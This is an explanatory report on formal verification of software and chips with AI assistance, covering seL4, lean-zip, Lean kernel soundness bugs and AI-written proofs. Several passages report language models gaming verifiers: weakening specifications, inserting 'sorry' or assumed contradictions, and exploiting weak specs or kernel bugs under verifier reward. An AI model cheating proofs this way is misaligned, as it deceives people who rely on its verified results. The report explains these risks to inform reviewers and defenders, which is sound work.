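The best-known proof about a large program concerns seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart and passes messages between them. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and its developers spent about 20 person-years on the proof, or some 435 lines of C per person-year. The proof has about 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, roughly 23 for each line of C. The May 2026 call for proposals from Ammann's programme gives higher figures, 27 person-years for 9,300 lines,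 which probably include the kernel's assembly code and more of the surrounding work.

Other projects took less effort. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) puts the usual ratio of proof to code between 3:1 and 10:1. Even so, few organisations could afford such work, and those that could used it mainly for kernels, compilers and cryptography.

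The seL4 team proved that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification requires. The proof rules out whole classes of bugs, including writing past the end of a buffer and using memory the program has already freed.

### How the HACMS vehicles stood up to attack

DARPA, the American defence research agency, tested the value of such proofs in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), it began by giving professional attackers six weeks and full access to documents and source code. The attackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. In one attack, they connected to a quadcopter in flight, cut off its operator, and flew it themselves.

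The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, producing about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that it was memory safe, that it would drop every malformed or unauthenticated message, and that every valid message it received would eventually reach the motor controller. The attackers again had six weeks and the source code, but they could not break in by radio. Hardware attacks and physical access were out of scope.

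This quadcopter, however, used the eChronos operating system instead of seL4, along with a language that produces memory-safe C. The original had almost no security, and the researchers added authentication and rewrote much of the code while proving properties of it. We therefore can't tell from comparing the two quadcopters how much the proofs themselves contributed.

The later work on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter, is better evidence about seL4. Cofer (2018) describes using a verified microkernel to enforce separation between the vehicle's software components. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019), attackers struck the mission computer in flight through rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. They compromised some subsystems but could not affect the aircraft's safe operation.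 Most of the software on board had not been proved correct. The kernel's proof mattered because the kernel stopped a compromised camera program from reaching anything else.

Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016) reported that the attackers, from the firms Draper and AIS, had so far failed to break into anything the HACMS air team had built. This is impressive, but it is still a test result from a few attackers working for limited periods, and it predates AI systems that search for vulnerabilities.

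### How a model repairs its own proof

A language model can do much of the work because a verifier can check every attempt. The model receives a specification and writes a program together with its invariants or proof. The verifier accepts the result or returns an error message. If the model left total = sum(s, i) out of the loop above, Dafny would report that it could not prove the postcondition. The model would then use the message to add the missing line and resubmit the program. This process repeats until the verifier accepts the program or the budget runs out.

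The specification has to stay fixed while the model works, or the model can succeed by weakening it. In *TrustedCode*, Danial and Khan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, translate ten small Python functions into a verification language and write their specifications, with up to ten attempts at each function. The model needed all ten attempts to verify a function that sums an array, and it never verified bubble sort, a simple sorting algorithm. Danial and Khan observed that it fell back on the simplest specification when it could not prove a complicated postcondition.

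A model can also cheat more crudely, by telling Dafny to assume a contradiction, from which anything follows, or by writing "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A simple search of the submitted text finds most of these tricks, but weaknesses in the specification itself are harder to detect. When Tan trained a model with the verifier's verdict as the reward, its score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because it had learned to exploit weak specifications. After he removed the flawed tasks and let the model see the verifier's messages over several turns, the score rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, a smaller but more believable gain.

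More rounds of repair help some models far more than others. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the success rate of Gemini-3 Flash in Dafny nearly tripled over 15 rounds. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about three, and did at least as well when it used the same amount of computation on fresh attempts. The obstacles also varied by language. In Dafny, Gemini soon got past syntax errors and could work on the logic. In Verus it kept making syntax and type errors, and in Lean it often cited theorems that do not exist.

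### Success rates on short algorithms

AlgoVeri, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, has 77 textbook algorithms and data structures, such as heaps, shortest paths and Gaussian elimination, with matching specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Each would take about one lecture to teach. The model has to write both the program and its proof. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the percentage that the verifier accepted, and the second is the percentage left after another language model removed solutions that cheated or did not implement the requested algorithm.

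| Model and attempts | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds | 49.4 / 42.9 | 14.3 / 11.7 | 23.4 / 11.7 |
| Gemini-3 Flash, 15 rounds | 55.8 / 40.3 | 26.0 / 24.7 | 9.1 / 7.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 10 runs of 15 rounds | 44.2 / 28.6 | 13.0 / 10.4 | 26.0 / 14.3 |

Gemini's final score in Lean is 6 of the 77 tasks. The second figures are a little low as a measure of correctness, because the filter also removes correct programs that use a simpler and slower method than the one requested. All three models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones would probably do better.

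Success rates are much higher on other benchmarks. On the 2025 vericoding benchmark, which has 12,504 specifications, ordinary language models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the benchmark's large share of very simple tasks. They also cite the company Harmonic's claim of 96.8% on Verina, but that figure is for finding proofs, and the tasks are easier. A success rate therefore means little unless the reader also knows how large the tasks are and what the model was given at the start.

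Tan's results suggest that better search helps on small tasks. He built a system for Lean that breaks a proof into smaller goals and revises the parts that fail. On a pilot set, it raised the success rate from 46.2% to 69.2% without changing the model. On Verina, it solved 7 of 42 tasks that it had previously failed.

### Large, concurrent and production systems

Tan also built a benchmark from the proofs for curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that the messaging service Signal uses. These proofs depend on definitions and lemmas spread across the whole repository. He describes his preliminary results as weak.

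People working with AI do better on real code. Microsoft is rewriting its core cryptographic library, SymCrypt, in Rust. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, where the team proves it correct. The Lean presentation describes proofs about the code as its engineers wrote it, without restricting them to a subset of Rust that is easier to verify, and quotes Son Ho of Microsoft: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." AI-assisted proof has therefore reached production code, but the presentation gives no figures for how much of the library has a proof, how many hours people spent, or how often the AI failed, so there is no success rate to compare with the benchmarks.

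Ilya Sergey formalised and verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). This component checks how programs use references to data. The work came to 39,000 lines of Lean and took 27 working days with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Sergey estimates that it would have taken five to six months without AI. Nobody did the project that way to test the estimate, but a saving of several months is plausible. The models repaired proofs and handled routine cases. Sergey devised the new proof strategies himself, and spent two days on the reasoning about function calls alone.

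Large programs are also difficult to verify because generating verification conditions inside a proof assistant has taken time that grows faster than the program's length. Better language models do not remove this problem. Lean's developers rebuilt part of the framework to fix it, and report time proportional to program length on a test program with up to 1,000 repeated steps. They say that code as large as Signal's would otherwise be too slow to verify.

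Concurrent programs run several activities at once. The steps of these activities can interleave in a vast number of ways, and an invariant has to hold after every one of them. Ammann's programme lists the behaviour of memory shared by several processors as a subject that still lacks settled definitions. Proofs about protocols, which leave out such details, are further along. De Moura describes Veil, a tool built on Lean. Sergey's group used it to prove that the participants in Rabia, a randomised agreement protocol, always reach the same decision, however many there are. The work also exposed an inconsistency in an earlier formal verification of Rabia. For simpler protocols, Claude Code can find most of the invariants within minutes. But a proof about a protocol covers a program only if someone also proves that the program follows the protocol.

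### The compression library lean-zip

Kim Morrison, a research engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean with little human guidance. De Moura reports that Claude wrote a readable version that passed zlib's existing tests, then stated and proved theorems about it. When he wrote, work was still under way on a faster version with a proof that it matches the readable one.

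The main theorem has the same form as the one about the toy compressor. For every array of bytes and every compression level,

if size(data) < 1024 × 1024 × 1024, then decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

The 1 GiB limit does not come from the zlib format. Lean normally needs evidence that a function terminates, and a common way to provide it is to give the function a number, known as fuel, that falls by one at each step. The proof then has to assume that the data is small enough for the fuel to last. De Moura says that Claude chose a limit sufficient to complete the proof and that a human engineer would probably have removed it. The theorem does not cover larger files, although the program may well work on them. By June 2026 the theorem had been changed so that the caller sets a maximum output size, and any data within that size comes back intact.

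The round-trip theorem doesn't show that lean-zip handles real zlib data, because a compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. Evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as the tests lean-zip passes. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, so it doesn't directly cover archives that the insurer's customers make with other software or that an attacker builds by hand. The insurer still needs the stronger property from its own specification, that every file in an accepted archive comes out intact.

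The programmer kirancodes then had an AI agent, Claude, attack the library, as described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. kirancodes first removed the theorems and documentation, so that signs that the code had been verified would not lead Claude to give up early. Claude used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 attack files based on known flaws in zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

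One bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of a ZIP file. Nobody had proved anything about this parser. It took the compressed size from a header and tried to read that many bytes without checking the size against the length of the file. A 156-byte archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program checks the size first.

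The other bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. ZIP64, an extension of the ZIP format for large archives, allows eight-byte sizes, so a header can specify n = 2^64 − 1. The sum is then 2^64 + 23, which a 64-bit machine stores as 23. The runtime reserves only 23 bytes, and the program may then write far more data than that. This buffer overflow affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, when a fix was pending.

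Both attacks exploited the compressed size, which the parser didn't check. If the parser had rejected any compressed size larger than the file, neither attack would have worked against lean-zip, though other Lean programs could still have triggered the runtime bug. The insurer should therefore begin its own proof with the headers, where the attacker's data first arrives.

The 105 million runs are good evidence that the library is robust, but weaker evidence about the theorem. Lean prevents most memory errors in any program written in it, even without further proofs, and Claude credited Lean's type system in its own assessment. Fuzzing for crashes would also miss a decompressor that returned the wrong bytes without crashing, which is the error the theorem rules out. kirancodes compares the outcome with an earlier study of CompCert, a verified C compiler, in which testers found bugs only in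 the parts without a proof.

### When the code or the tools change

A proof applies to one version of the code, and most software changes often. Suppose an engineer speeds up the loop above by adding two sizes on each pass. The postcondition stays the same, but the old invariant no longer describes how i changes, and an odd number of files must be handled separately. The verifier will reject the program until somebody updates the annotations.

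Solver-based proofs can also fail when nobody has changed the program. A solver uses rules of thumb to decide which facts to try first. A new release or a harmless rewording of the specification can change its search, so a proof that used to take a second runs out of time. De Moura considers this a serious defect, and according to the Lean presentation, it made whole-program proofs with Z3 too brittle at Microsoft. Proofs in Lean also break, for instance when a library theorem is renamed, but the failure appears at a particular step, which a person or a model can repair.

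AI is well suited to this sort of repair, because the old proof shows how the argument went and the verifier checks whether the repaired proof is correct. Sergey's project relies on such repair, as does SymCrypt, where engineers keep adding optimisations for particular chips. The last step of lean-zip reduces the amount of repair needed in another way. The team keeps a simple version of the program with all its theorems and proves only that the fast version gives the same results. When the fast version changes, only the proof of equivalence has to change.

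A team that lets an agent repair proofs should keep the specification in a file the agent cannot edit and have a person approve any change to it. The team should also pin the version of each tool and recheck every proof before each release. A buyer can ask for the theorem for the version it is getting. By June, anyone who had relied on lean-zip's 1 GiB theorem would have been using a function with a different guarantee.

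### Pairing builders with attackers

Ammann's current programme at ARIA combines these lessons. Its May 2026 call offered £20m for three to six "blue teams", at roughly £2.5m to £3.5m each, and one independent red team to attack what they build. A blue team spends the first six weeks of each sprint building and verifying a component. The red team, which can watch the work throughout, then has one week to break it. The last week is for reviewing the attack and choosing the next target. ARIA expects teams of two to four people and computing budgets that average up to £200,000 per sprint. Proposed targets include the software that runs AI models and the proof tools.

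The call gives three reasons for attacking verified software: the specification may be incomplete, the threat model may omit a real attack, and the trusted base may contain a false assumption. lean-zip had the first and third problems. The call excludes phishing, misconfiguration, tampering with suppliers and physical side channels, such as a chip's power use. It estimates that the attacks it hopes to eliminate account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

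Ammann's programme now says it is funding eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The call set a start date of 1 September 2026, which puts the first week of attacks in mid-October. One week is short compared with the six the HACMS attackers had, but Claude found the overflow in Lean's runtime in less than a day.

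## Checking the proof and what it takes for granted

Suppose an AI system gives the insurer a two-million-line Lean proof that its archive reader is safe. Nobody at the insurer can read the proof, and the system that wrote it may have made mistakes or taken shortcuts. The insurer can still rely on the proof if Lean's kernel accepts it, but then has to establish exactly what the kernel checked and which assumptions it left unchecked.

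### How a kernel checks a proof

In Lean, a statement is a type, just as "whole number" and "list" are types, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. To check the proof, the kernel computes the expression's type and compares it with the statement.

Suppose the insurer already has a theorem h: for every archive x, if the reader accepts x, then total(x) ≤ 500. It also has a proof a that the reader accepts one particular archive, z. Applying h to z and a should prove that total(z) ≤ 500. The kernel checks this in four steps:

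1. The theorem h needs an archive and a proof that the reader accepts that archive.
2. Since z is an archive, the kernel puts z in place of x. The condition becomes "the reader accepts z".
3. The type of a is "the reader accepts z", which matches the condition.
4. The result therefore has the type total(z) ≤ 500.

If a were a proof about some other archive, step 3 would fail and the kernel would reject the expression. A large proof contains millions of such steps. The check doesn't depend on who took a step or why, so an untrusted language model can write the proof.

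The kernel also has to check definitions, because a badly formed definition can make a contradiction provable. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so a single gap in the kernel can be enough to make any statement provable, even a false one.

### A reviewer's procedure

The kernel confirms only that the proof proves the statement as written in Lean, so a reviewer should begin with that statement and its definitions. As the company noze notes in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an error here causes no visible failure, only "a theorem that is true and off target". Subtraction is a common source of such errors because Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 5 − 7 is 0. If the insurer's size limit is written as 500 − total(x) ≥ 0 instead of total(x) ≤ 500, it looks right but also holds for an archive that unpacks to 900 MB, because 500 − 900 is also 0.

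The reviewer also can't rely on a definition's name. If the theorem mentions "SafeArchive", she has to read that definition, then the definitions it relies on, and so on, until she reaches a widely used library. She can skip the lemmas and the proof itself, however long they are.

Next she lists the axioms, which are statements the proof uses without proving them. Lean's command `#print axioms` finds them all, including those that enter through a lemma. Ordinary Lean proofs use at most three:

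- propext: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- Quot.sound: when someone groups related objects together, Lean can treat the members of a group as equal.
- Classical.choice: if a type has at least one element, a proof can pick one.

Any other axiom needs an explanation, though there may be a good one. For example, Google engineers are building a tool called Anneal. According to the Lean presentation from June, it lets developers state as an axiom what an opaque, unsafe piece of Rust code does. The reviewer should read such axioms as carefully as the specification.

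The same command reveals unfinished steps, because Lean records each "sorry" as an axiom called sorryAx. A plain text search for "sorry" is less reliable. In the release that noze describes, for example, the main files contain no "sorry", but the word does occur in a folder of statements included for an independent recheck.

So far the reviewer has trusted Lean's own output, which is reasonable if the author is honest. But a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean compiles it, and a malicious program can interfere with the kernel or change what appears on the screen. For proofs from doubtful sources, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator. It takes a reference file containing the intended statement, confirms that the submission proves exactly that statement with no extra axioms, and replays the proof through the kernel.

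The reviewer can also export the proof to a file that contains definitions and proof steps but no programs to run, and give it to checkers that other people wrote. Two of these are Nanoda, a kernel written in Rust, and lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean itself. Anyone can submit another kernel to a public site called the kernel arena. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one of them has an error.

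Finally, she lists the trusted base. To believe the theorem, she relies on the checkers, the compilers that built them and the machine they ran on. To believe that the insurer's running program behaves as the theorem states, she also relies on everything from that program's own compiler to the chip, including the runtime, where Claude found the overflow. Teams can change this list through their design choices. For example, Amazon uses SampCert, a verified Lean program that generates the random noise that protects individuals in published statistics. SampCert uses its own tool for extracting code instead of the Lean compiler, so the reviewer can remove that compiler from her list but has to add the extractor.

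### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A serious gap in Lean's official kernel came to light in July 2026 through the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 3, for example, you get 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian, contains excerpts from de Moura's postmortem. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance and containing no "sorry". On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, the statement that is never true, and reported the error. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour, and Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements before they merged it.

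The error concerned nested inductive types, whose values contain collections of the same type, as a folder can contain a list of folders. Some of these types have a phantom parameter, a label in the definition that none of the stored data uses. According to the Lean release notes, the kernel handled this combination incompletely and bypassed the type checker. This was like skipping step 3 in the example above and accepting a proof about the wrong archive. The fix adds the missing type check.

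Comparator didn't protect against this error, because it replays proofs through the same kernel. Nanoda doesn't have the error, but it accepted Kumar's disproof because the disproof also exploited an unrelated flaw in Nanoda. Someone else had already reported that flaw, and Nanoda's developers had fixed it only shortly before, so an up-to-date copy should have rejected the disproof.

Two such tricks usually don't work together, because each checker should reject the part aimed at the other. Lean's developers write that the nature of this bug made the combination possible, presumably because the official kernel never examined the part meant for Nanoda.

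The case also revived an argument about how much a kernel should do. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* acknowledges that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had such errors. But Isabelle's usual logic builds lists, trees and similar types out of simpler ones, in code outside the kernel. A mistake in that code normally makes a definition fail rather than letting a false theorem through. Lean's kernel has its own rules for such types, so a mistake in those rules is much more dangerous.

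Patrick Hulin had already used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a different kernel bug, which Lean (2026) version 4.32.1 fixed on 22 July, three days before Kumar's disproof appeared. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit that bug, so comparator users were safe from it. A later Lean release fixed more kernel bugs. Some could be exploited only in the same way, but others survived export and could make comparator accept an invalid proof unless the reviewer also used an external checker. The Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, has promised more testing and more independent checkers.

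A reviewer should therefore record the version of every checker she used and keep the exported proof. When someone fixes a bug in a kernel, she can run the repaired version on the old export. A proof written in good faith will nearly always pass again, because its author had no reason to exploit the bug.

### A string function with two meanings

In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Its short false proof worked in Lean versions up to 4.33.1 without any kernel error.

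Lean can settle a claim about a particular calculation in two ways. Lean's kernel can work through the logical definitions of the functions, which is slow, or the `native_decide` command can compile the calculation to machine code, run it, and add the answer to the proof as a new axiom. The second method is safe only if the compiled functions agree with their logical definitions.

For one low-level function that cuts a piece out of a string, the compiled code did not match the logical definition. When the function was called to extract a single byte at an extremely large position past the end of the string, the logical definition gave the empty string, but the compiled code gave the whole original string. The team used both results to prove that the empty string equals a non-empty one, and derived Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction.

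The kernel correctly derived the conclusion from its premises here, but one of the premises was a false axiom. `#print axioms` reveals the problem by listing a fourth axiom, with `native_decide` in its name, alongside the standard three. A reviewer who accepts only the standard three would have rejected the proof.

However, the listing covers only the theorem, and a customer's archive goes through the compiled reader. If the compiled version of a function differs from its logical definition, the reader can misbehave even though its theorem is true and uses only standard axioms. Trail of Bits found such a mismatch while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean's contributors merged a fix for the related memory-safety fault about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

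### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. His first version, two years earlier, had a serious gap that took two months of intensive checking to find.

In August 2026, a team at Anthropic had its Claude agents write the proof in Lean, which took eleven days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the finished proof has about 13 million lines, with 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. People set some priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

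The agents worked on prove2me, a platform that checks each theorem separately and assumes that the theorems it depends on are true. The platform marked the final theorem "Proved", but this wasn't yet a complete check, because two theorems that relied on each other, for instance, could both have passed. One agent told the team that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

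The next morning, the team recompiled everything outside the platform. A day later it built the whole proof as a single project, set up so that the build fails if the final theorem uses any axiom beyond the standard three. Comparator then confirmed the statement and replayed the proof through the official kernel. Nanoda, with small changes to make it faster, also accepted the proof.

The agents also reviewed each other's statements before trying to prove them. One false lemma passed a review and reached a second agent, which found a counterexample by computing a case that the first agent had only argued about. The reviews saved work, but correctness did not depend on them, because a sound kernel would have rejected any proof of the false lemma.

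Anthropic ran these checks on its own proof, but it published the files so that others can repeat them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a separate, human-written formalisation, examined the result. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* quotes him as saying that the proof establishes the theorem with no assumptions beyond the axioms of mathematics.

Nobody has refereed the 13 million lines as mathematics. The theorems named after mathematicians, such as Mazur's and Ribet's, cover only the special cases that the argument needs, and the documentation warns against citing them as the general results. These restrictions don't weaken the final theorem, because the project also derives the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, already contained. But they do make the proof hard to reuse. The proof is also hard to maintain,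 since a clean build takes nearly six hours on 96 processor cores, and moving from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed about a quarter of the proof files.

### The Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines

Mathematicians already had a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that they understood, but they had none for the Riemann Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, except those at the negative even integers. The location of the zeros governs how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof that he had developed with Claude. It has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

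A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran the official kernel and several other checkers on an inert export. Two of these checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), dozens of people rebuilt the files without errors, and two comparison tools confirmed that the theorem matches Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis.

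Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his own checks, which Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes. Nanoda accepted the export in under 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. With lean4lean, five files hit a computing limit and passed once he raised it. He confirmed that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. He also tested whether the theorem implies statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which is a good way to expose a faulty definition. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that his replay of the full export through the official kernel was still running on 22 November.

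Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks separately. His run of Nanoda covered 1,484,729 declarations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean*.

The proof also covers a generalised Riemann Hypothesis, but only for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. The name can refer to more than one version, so a reader who sees it in a headline still has to check which one the theorem states.

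People now have to understand why the proof works. Alpöge admits that parts of it are outside his expertise, and Rubinstein has published a draft explanation of its methods. In International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says nobody fully understands it yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided by early December whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

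The evidence that the theorem is true is still strong because its statement is short and its definitions were in Mathlib before Alpöge began. The insurer can run the same checkers on its archive proof, which is far smaller. But the insurer's theorem depends on definitions of "accepted archive" and "file content" written specifically for it, perhaps by the same AI system that wrote the proof. No one outside the company has reason to examine them, so the insurer has to review them itself.

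### When a model searches for any proof that passes

The usual argument for using several kernels is that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* puts it. This argument holds up well for accidental errors. If each of three checkers had a one in a thousand chance of missing such an error, and the chances were independent, all three would miss it one time in a billion.

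A model that searches for any proof the checkers will accept, however, can try millions of odd constructions and keep the one that works. Kumar's disproof shows that one file can get past two kernels with unrelated flaws. The danger is greatest when a developer trains a model by rewarding it for proofs the kernel accepts, because exploiting a kernel bug then earns the same reward as finding a real proof. Tan's model learned to exploit weak specifications in this way, and models have since helped people find real errors in Lean.

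False theorems about software are also harder to notice than false theorems in mathematics. A claimed disproof of a famous conjecture draws experts' attention within days, but a false proof that a program for reading archive files accesses only its own memory looks exactly like the result the insurer asked for.

Each additional checker still makes the search harder, because one file has to pass them all. Checkers with soundness proofs, such as con-leche, help more because they aim never to accept a wrong proof, but they still depend on assumptions. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean's logic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so a soundness proof has to assume something stronger. The compiler that builds the checker and the chip that runs it also have to work correctly. And all the checkers may read the same export, so a fault in the exporting program could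 make all of their results wrong.

Comparator and two up-to-date external checkers are probably enough for the insurer's archive reader. A model could cheat more easily by exploiting a weak definition than by getting a false proof past three kernels, so reviewers' time is better spent on the definitions. If a developer has trained or run the model against those same checkers for a long time, the insurer should add one that the model could not query, preferably one with a soundness proof. Reviewers should also look for strange constructions and ask why they are there. A proof about file sizes, for example, has little use for a nested type with a phantom parameter.

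## Verifying chip designs and the code closest to them

The chip is the last part of the trusted base of the insurer's archive reader, and every proof about the software assumes that the chip calculates correctly. Testing cannot establish this even for a small part of the chip. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. Most circuits are harder to test than an adder because they have memory. Their output also depends on earlier clock cycles, so a tester would have to try sequences of inputs.

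Engineers write a chip design in a language such as SystemVerilog. The design specifies how each register (a small store of bits) gets its next value from the registers' current values and the inputs. The main ways to verify the design are comparing it with another design, exploring the states it can reach, and proving theorems about its arithmetic.

### Comparing two designs

Equivalence checking proves that two designs give the same outputs for every input. Engineers use it after a person or tool has rewritten a circuit to make it smaller or faster. The checker connects both designs to the same inputs and uses a solver to search for a case in which their outputs differ. If there is none, the designs are equivalent.

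In an adder, each position takes a bit a, a bit b and a carry c from the position before it. It must pass on a carry when at least two of the three are 1. Here are two ways to calculate that:

- (a and b) or (c and (a or b))
- (a and b) or (c and (a xor b))

"a xor b" is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1, so it differs from "a or b" only when both are 1. In that case "a and b" is also 1, so both formulas give a carry. The two circuits therefore agree at every position where they receive the same carry. Both 32-bit adders start with a carry of 0, so 32 small steps cover all 2^64 pairs of inputs.

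Proving that two designs are equivalent is much harder for a solver when they share few intermediate values, as with multipliers built on different principles. An equivalence proof also doesn't show whether the original design was correct.

### Exploring every reachable state

Model checking explores all the states a design can reach and looks for one that violates a property. Suppose two computing units on an accelerator share a memory channel. An arbiter receives their requests and sets two grant bits, g1 and g2, which must never both be 1. A third bit, p, records which unit gets the channel if both request it at once. After each grant, priority passes to the other unit.

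The arbiter starts in the state (g1, g2, p) = (0, 0, 1). The table gives the next state for each combination of requests.

| Current state | No request | Only unit 1 asks | Only unit 2 asks | Both ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 2) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 2) |
| (1, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 2) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 2) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 2) |
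| (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 2) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |

The model checker fills in this table row by row. From the start state it finds (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), and from (1, 0, 2) it finds (0, 0, 2). The remaining rows lead to no new states, so the search is complete. The arbiter can reach four of the eight states that three bits allow, and none of those four has both grants set.

Suppose a designer leaves out p and grants the channel to any unit that requests it while the other unit doesn't hold it. If both units request the free channel at the same time, both get it. The model checker returns this run as a counterexample, but tests in which the units rarely make simultaneous requests could miss it.

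The specification must also require that a unit that keeps requesting the channel eventually gets it, to rule out an arbiter that never grants anything. For unit 1, let the rank be 1 when p = 2 and 0 when p = 1. The rank falls in every cycle in which the unit requests the channel but doesn't get it, and it can't go below zero, so the unit gets the channel within two cycles. This ranking function is the same kind of certificate as the count of unread bytes in the archive reader.

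### Limiting the growth in states

Every additional register bit doubles the number of possible states, a problem engineers call state explosion. A design with 300 bits has 2^300 states, or about 2 × 10^90. Model checkers reduce the problem by representing large sets of states as formulas, but *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) reports that checking even a small circuit module can take days or never finish.

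Engineers therefore often settle for bounded model checking, which covers only the first k clock cycles. The tool asks a solver for states s₀ to s_k that satisfy

Start(s₀) and Step(s₀, s₁) and … and Step(s_{k−1}, s_k) and (Bad(s₀) or … or Bad(s_k)).

A solution is a run that violates the property. If there is no solution, the design is safe for k cycles, but it may fail later. This is a full proof only if k is large enough to reach every state. For the arbiter, k = 2 is enough, but real designs often need a k that is far too large to check.

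Induction removes the time limit by showing that the starting state is good and that no step leads from a good state to a bad one. This proof can fail even when the property is true, because the second check also covers good states that the design never reaches. For example, a three-bit counter that runs from 0 to 5 and then returns to 0 never shows 7. It never reaches 6 either, but 6 counts as a good state and the next step from it is 7, so the proof fails. The stronger property that the counter never exceeds 5 can be proved by induction. Finding such a property is much like finding a loop invariant, and modern model checkers search for them automatically.

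Abstraction removes details that the property does not need. For the arbiter, the checker can ignore how the computing units work and assume that any request can arrive at any time. If the simplified design can do everything the real one can and never violates the property, the real design never violates it either. But a violation may be a false alarm, caused by behaviour that only the simplified design has. *NeuroAbs* (2026) uses an older language model, GPT-4o mini, to suggest simplifications. An SMT solver then checks that each one keeps all the original behaviour, so a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof.

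### Training a neural network as a certificate

In work partly funded by Ammann's programme at ARIA, Giacobbe and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as ranking functions. Their method starts with an automaton, a small state machine that runs alongside the design and is used to detect violations of a given property. Some of the automaton's states are marked, and a run violates the property only if it visits marked states infinitely often. The network assigns a number to each combined state of the design and automaton. That number must fall on every step out of a marked state and never rise on any other step. Because the number can't fall forever, no run can visit marked states infinitely often, and so no run can violate the property.

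They train the network on random simulated runs until it meets both conditions on that data. Then they convert it to integer arithmetic and use an SMT solver to search for any step of the design that breaks a condition. If the solver finds one, they add it to the training data and try again. If no such step exists, the network is a valid certificate.

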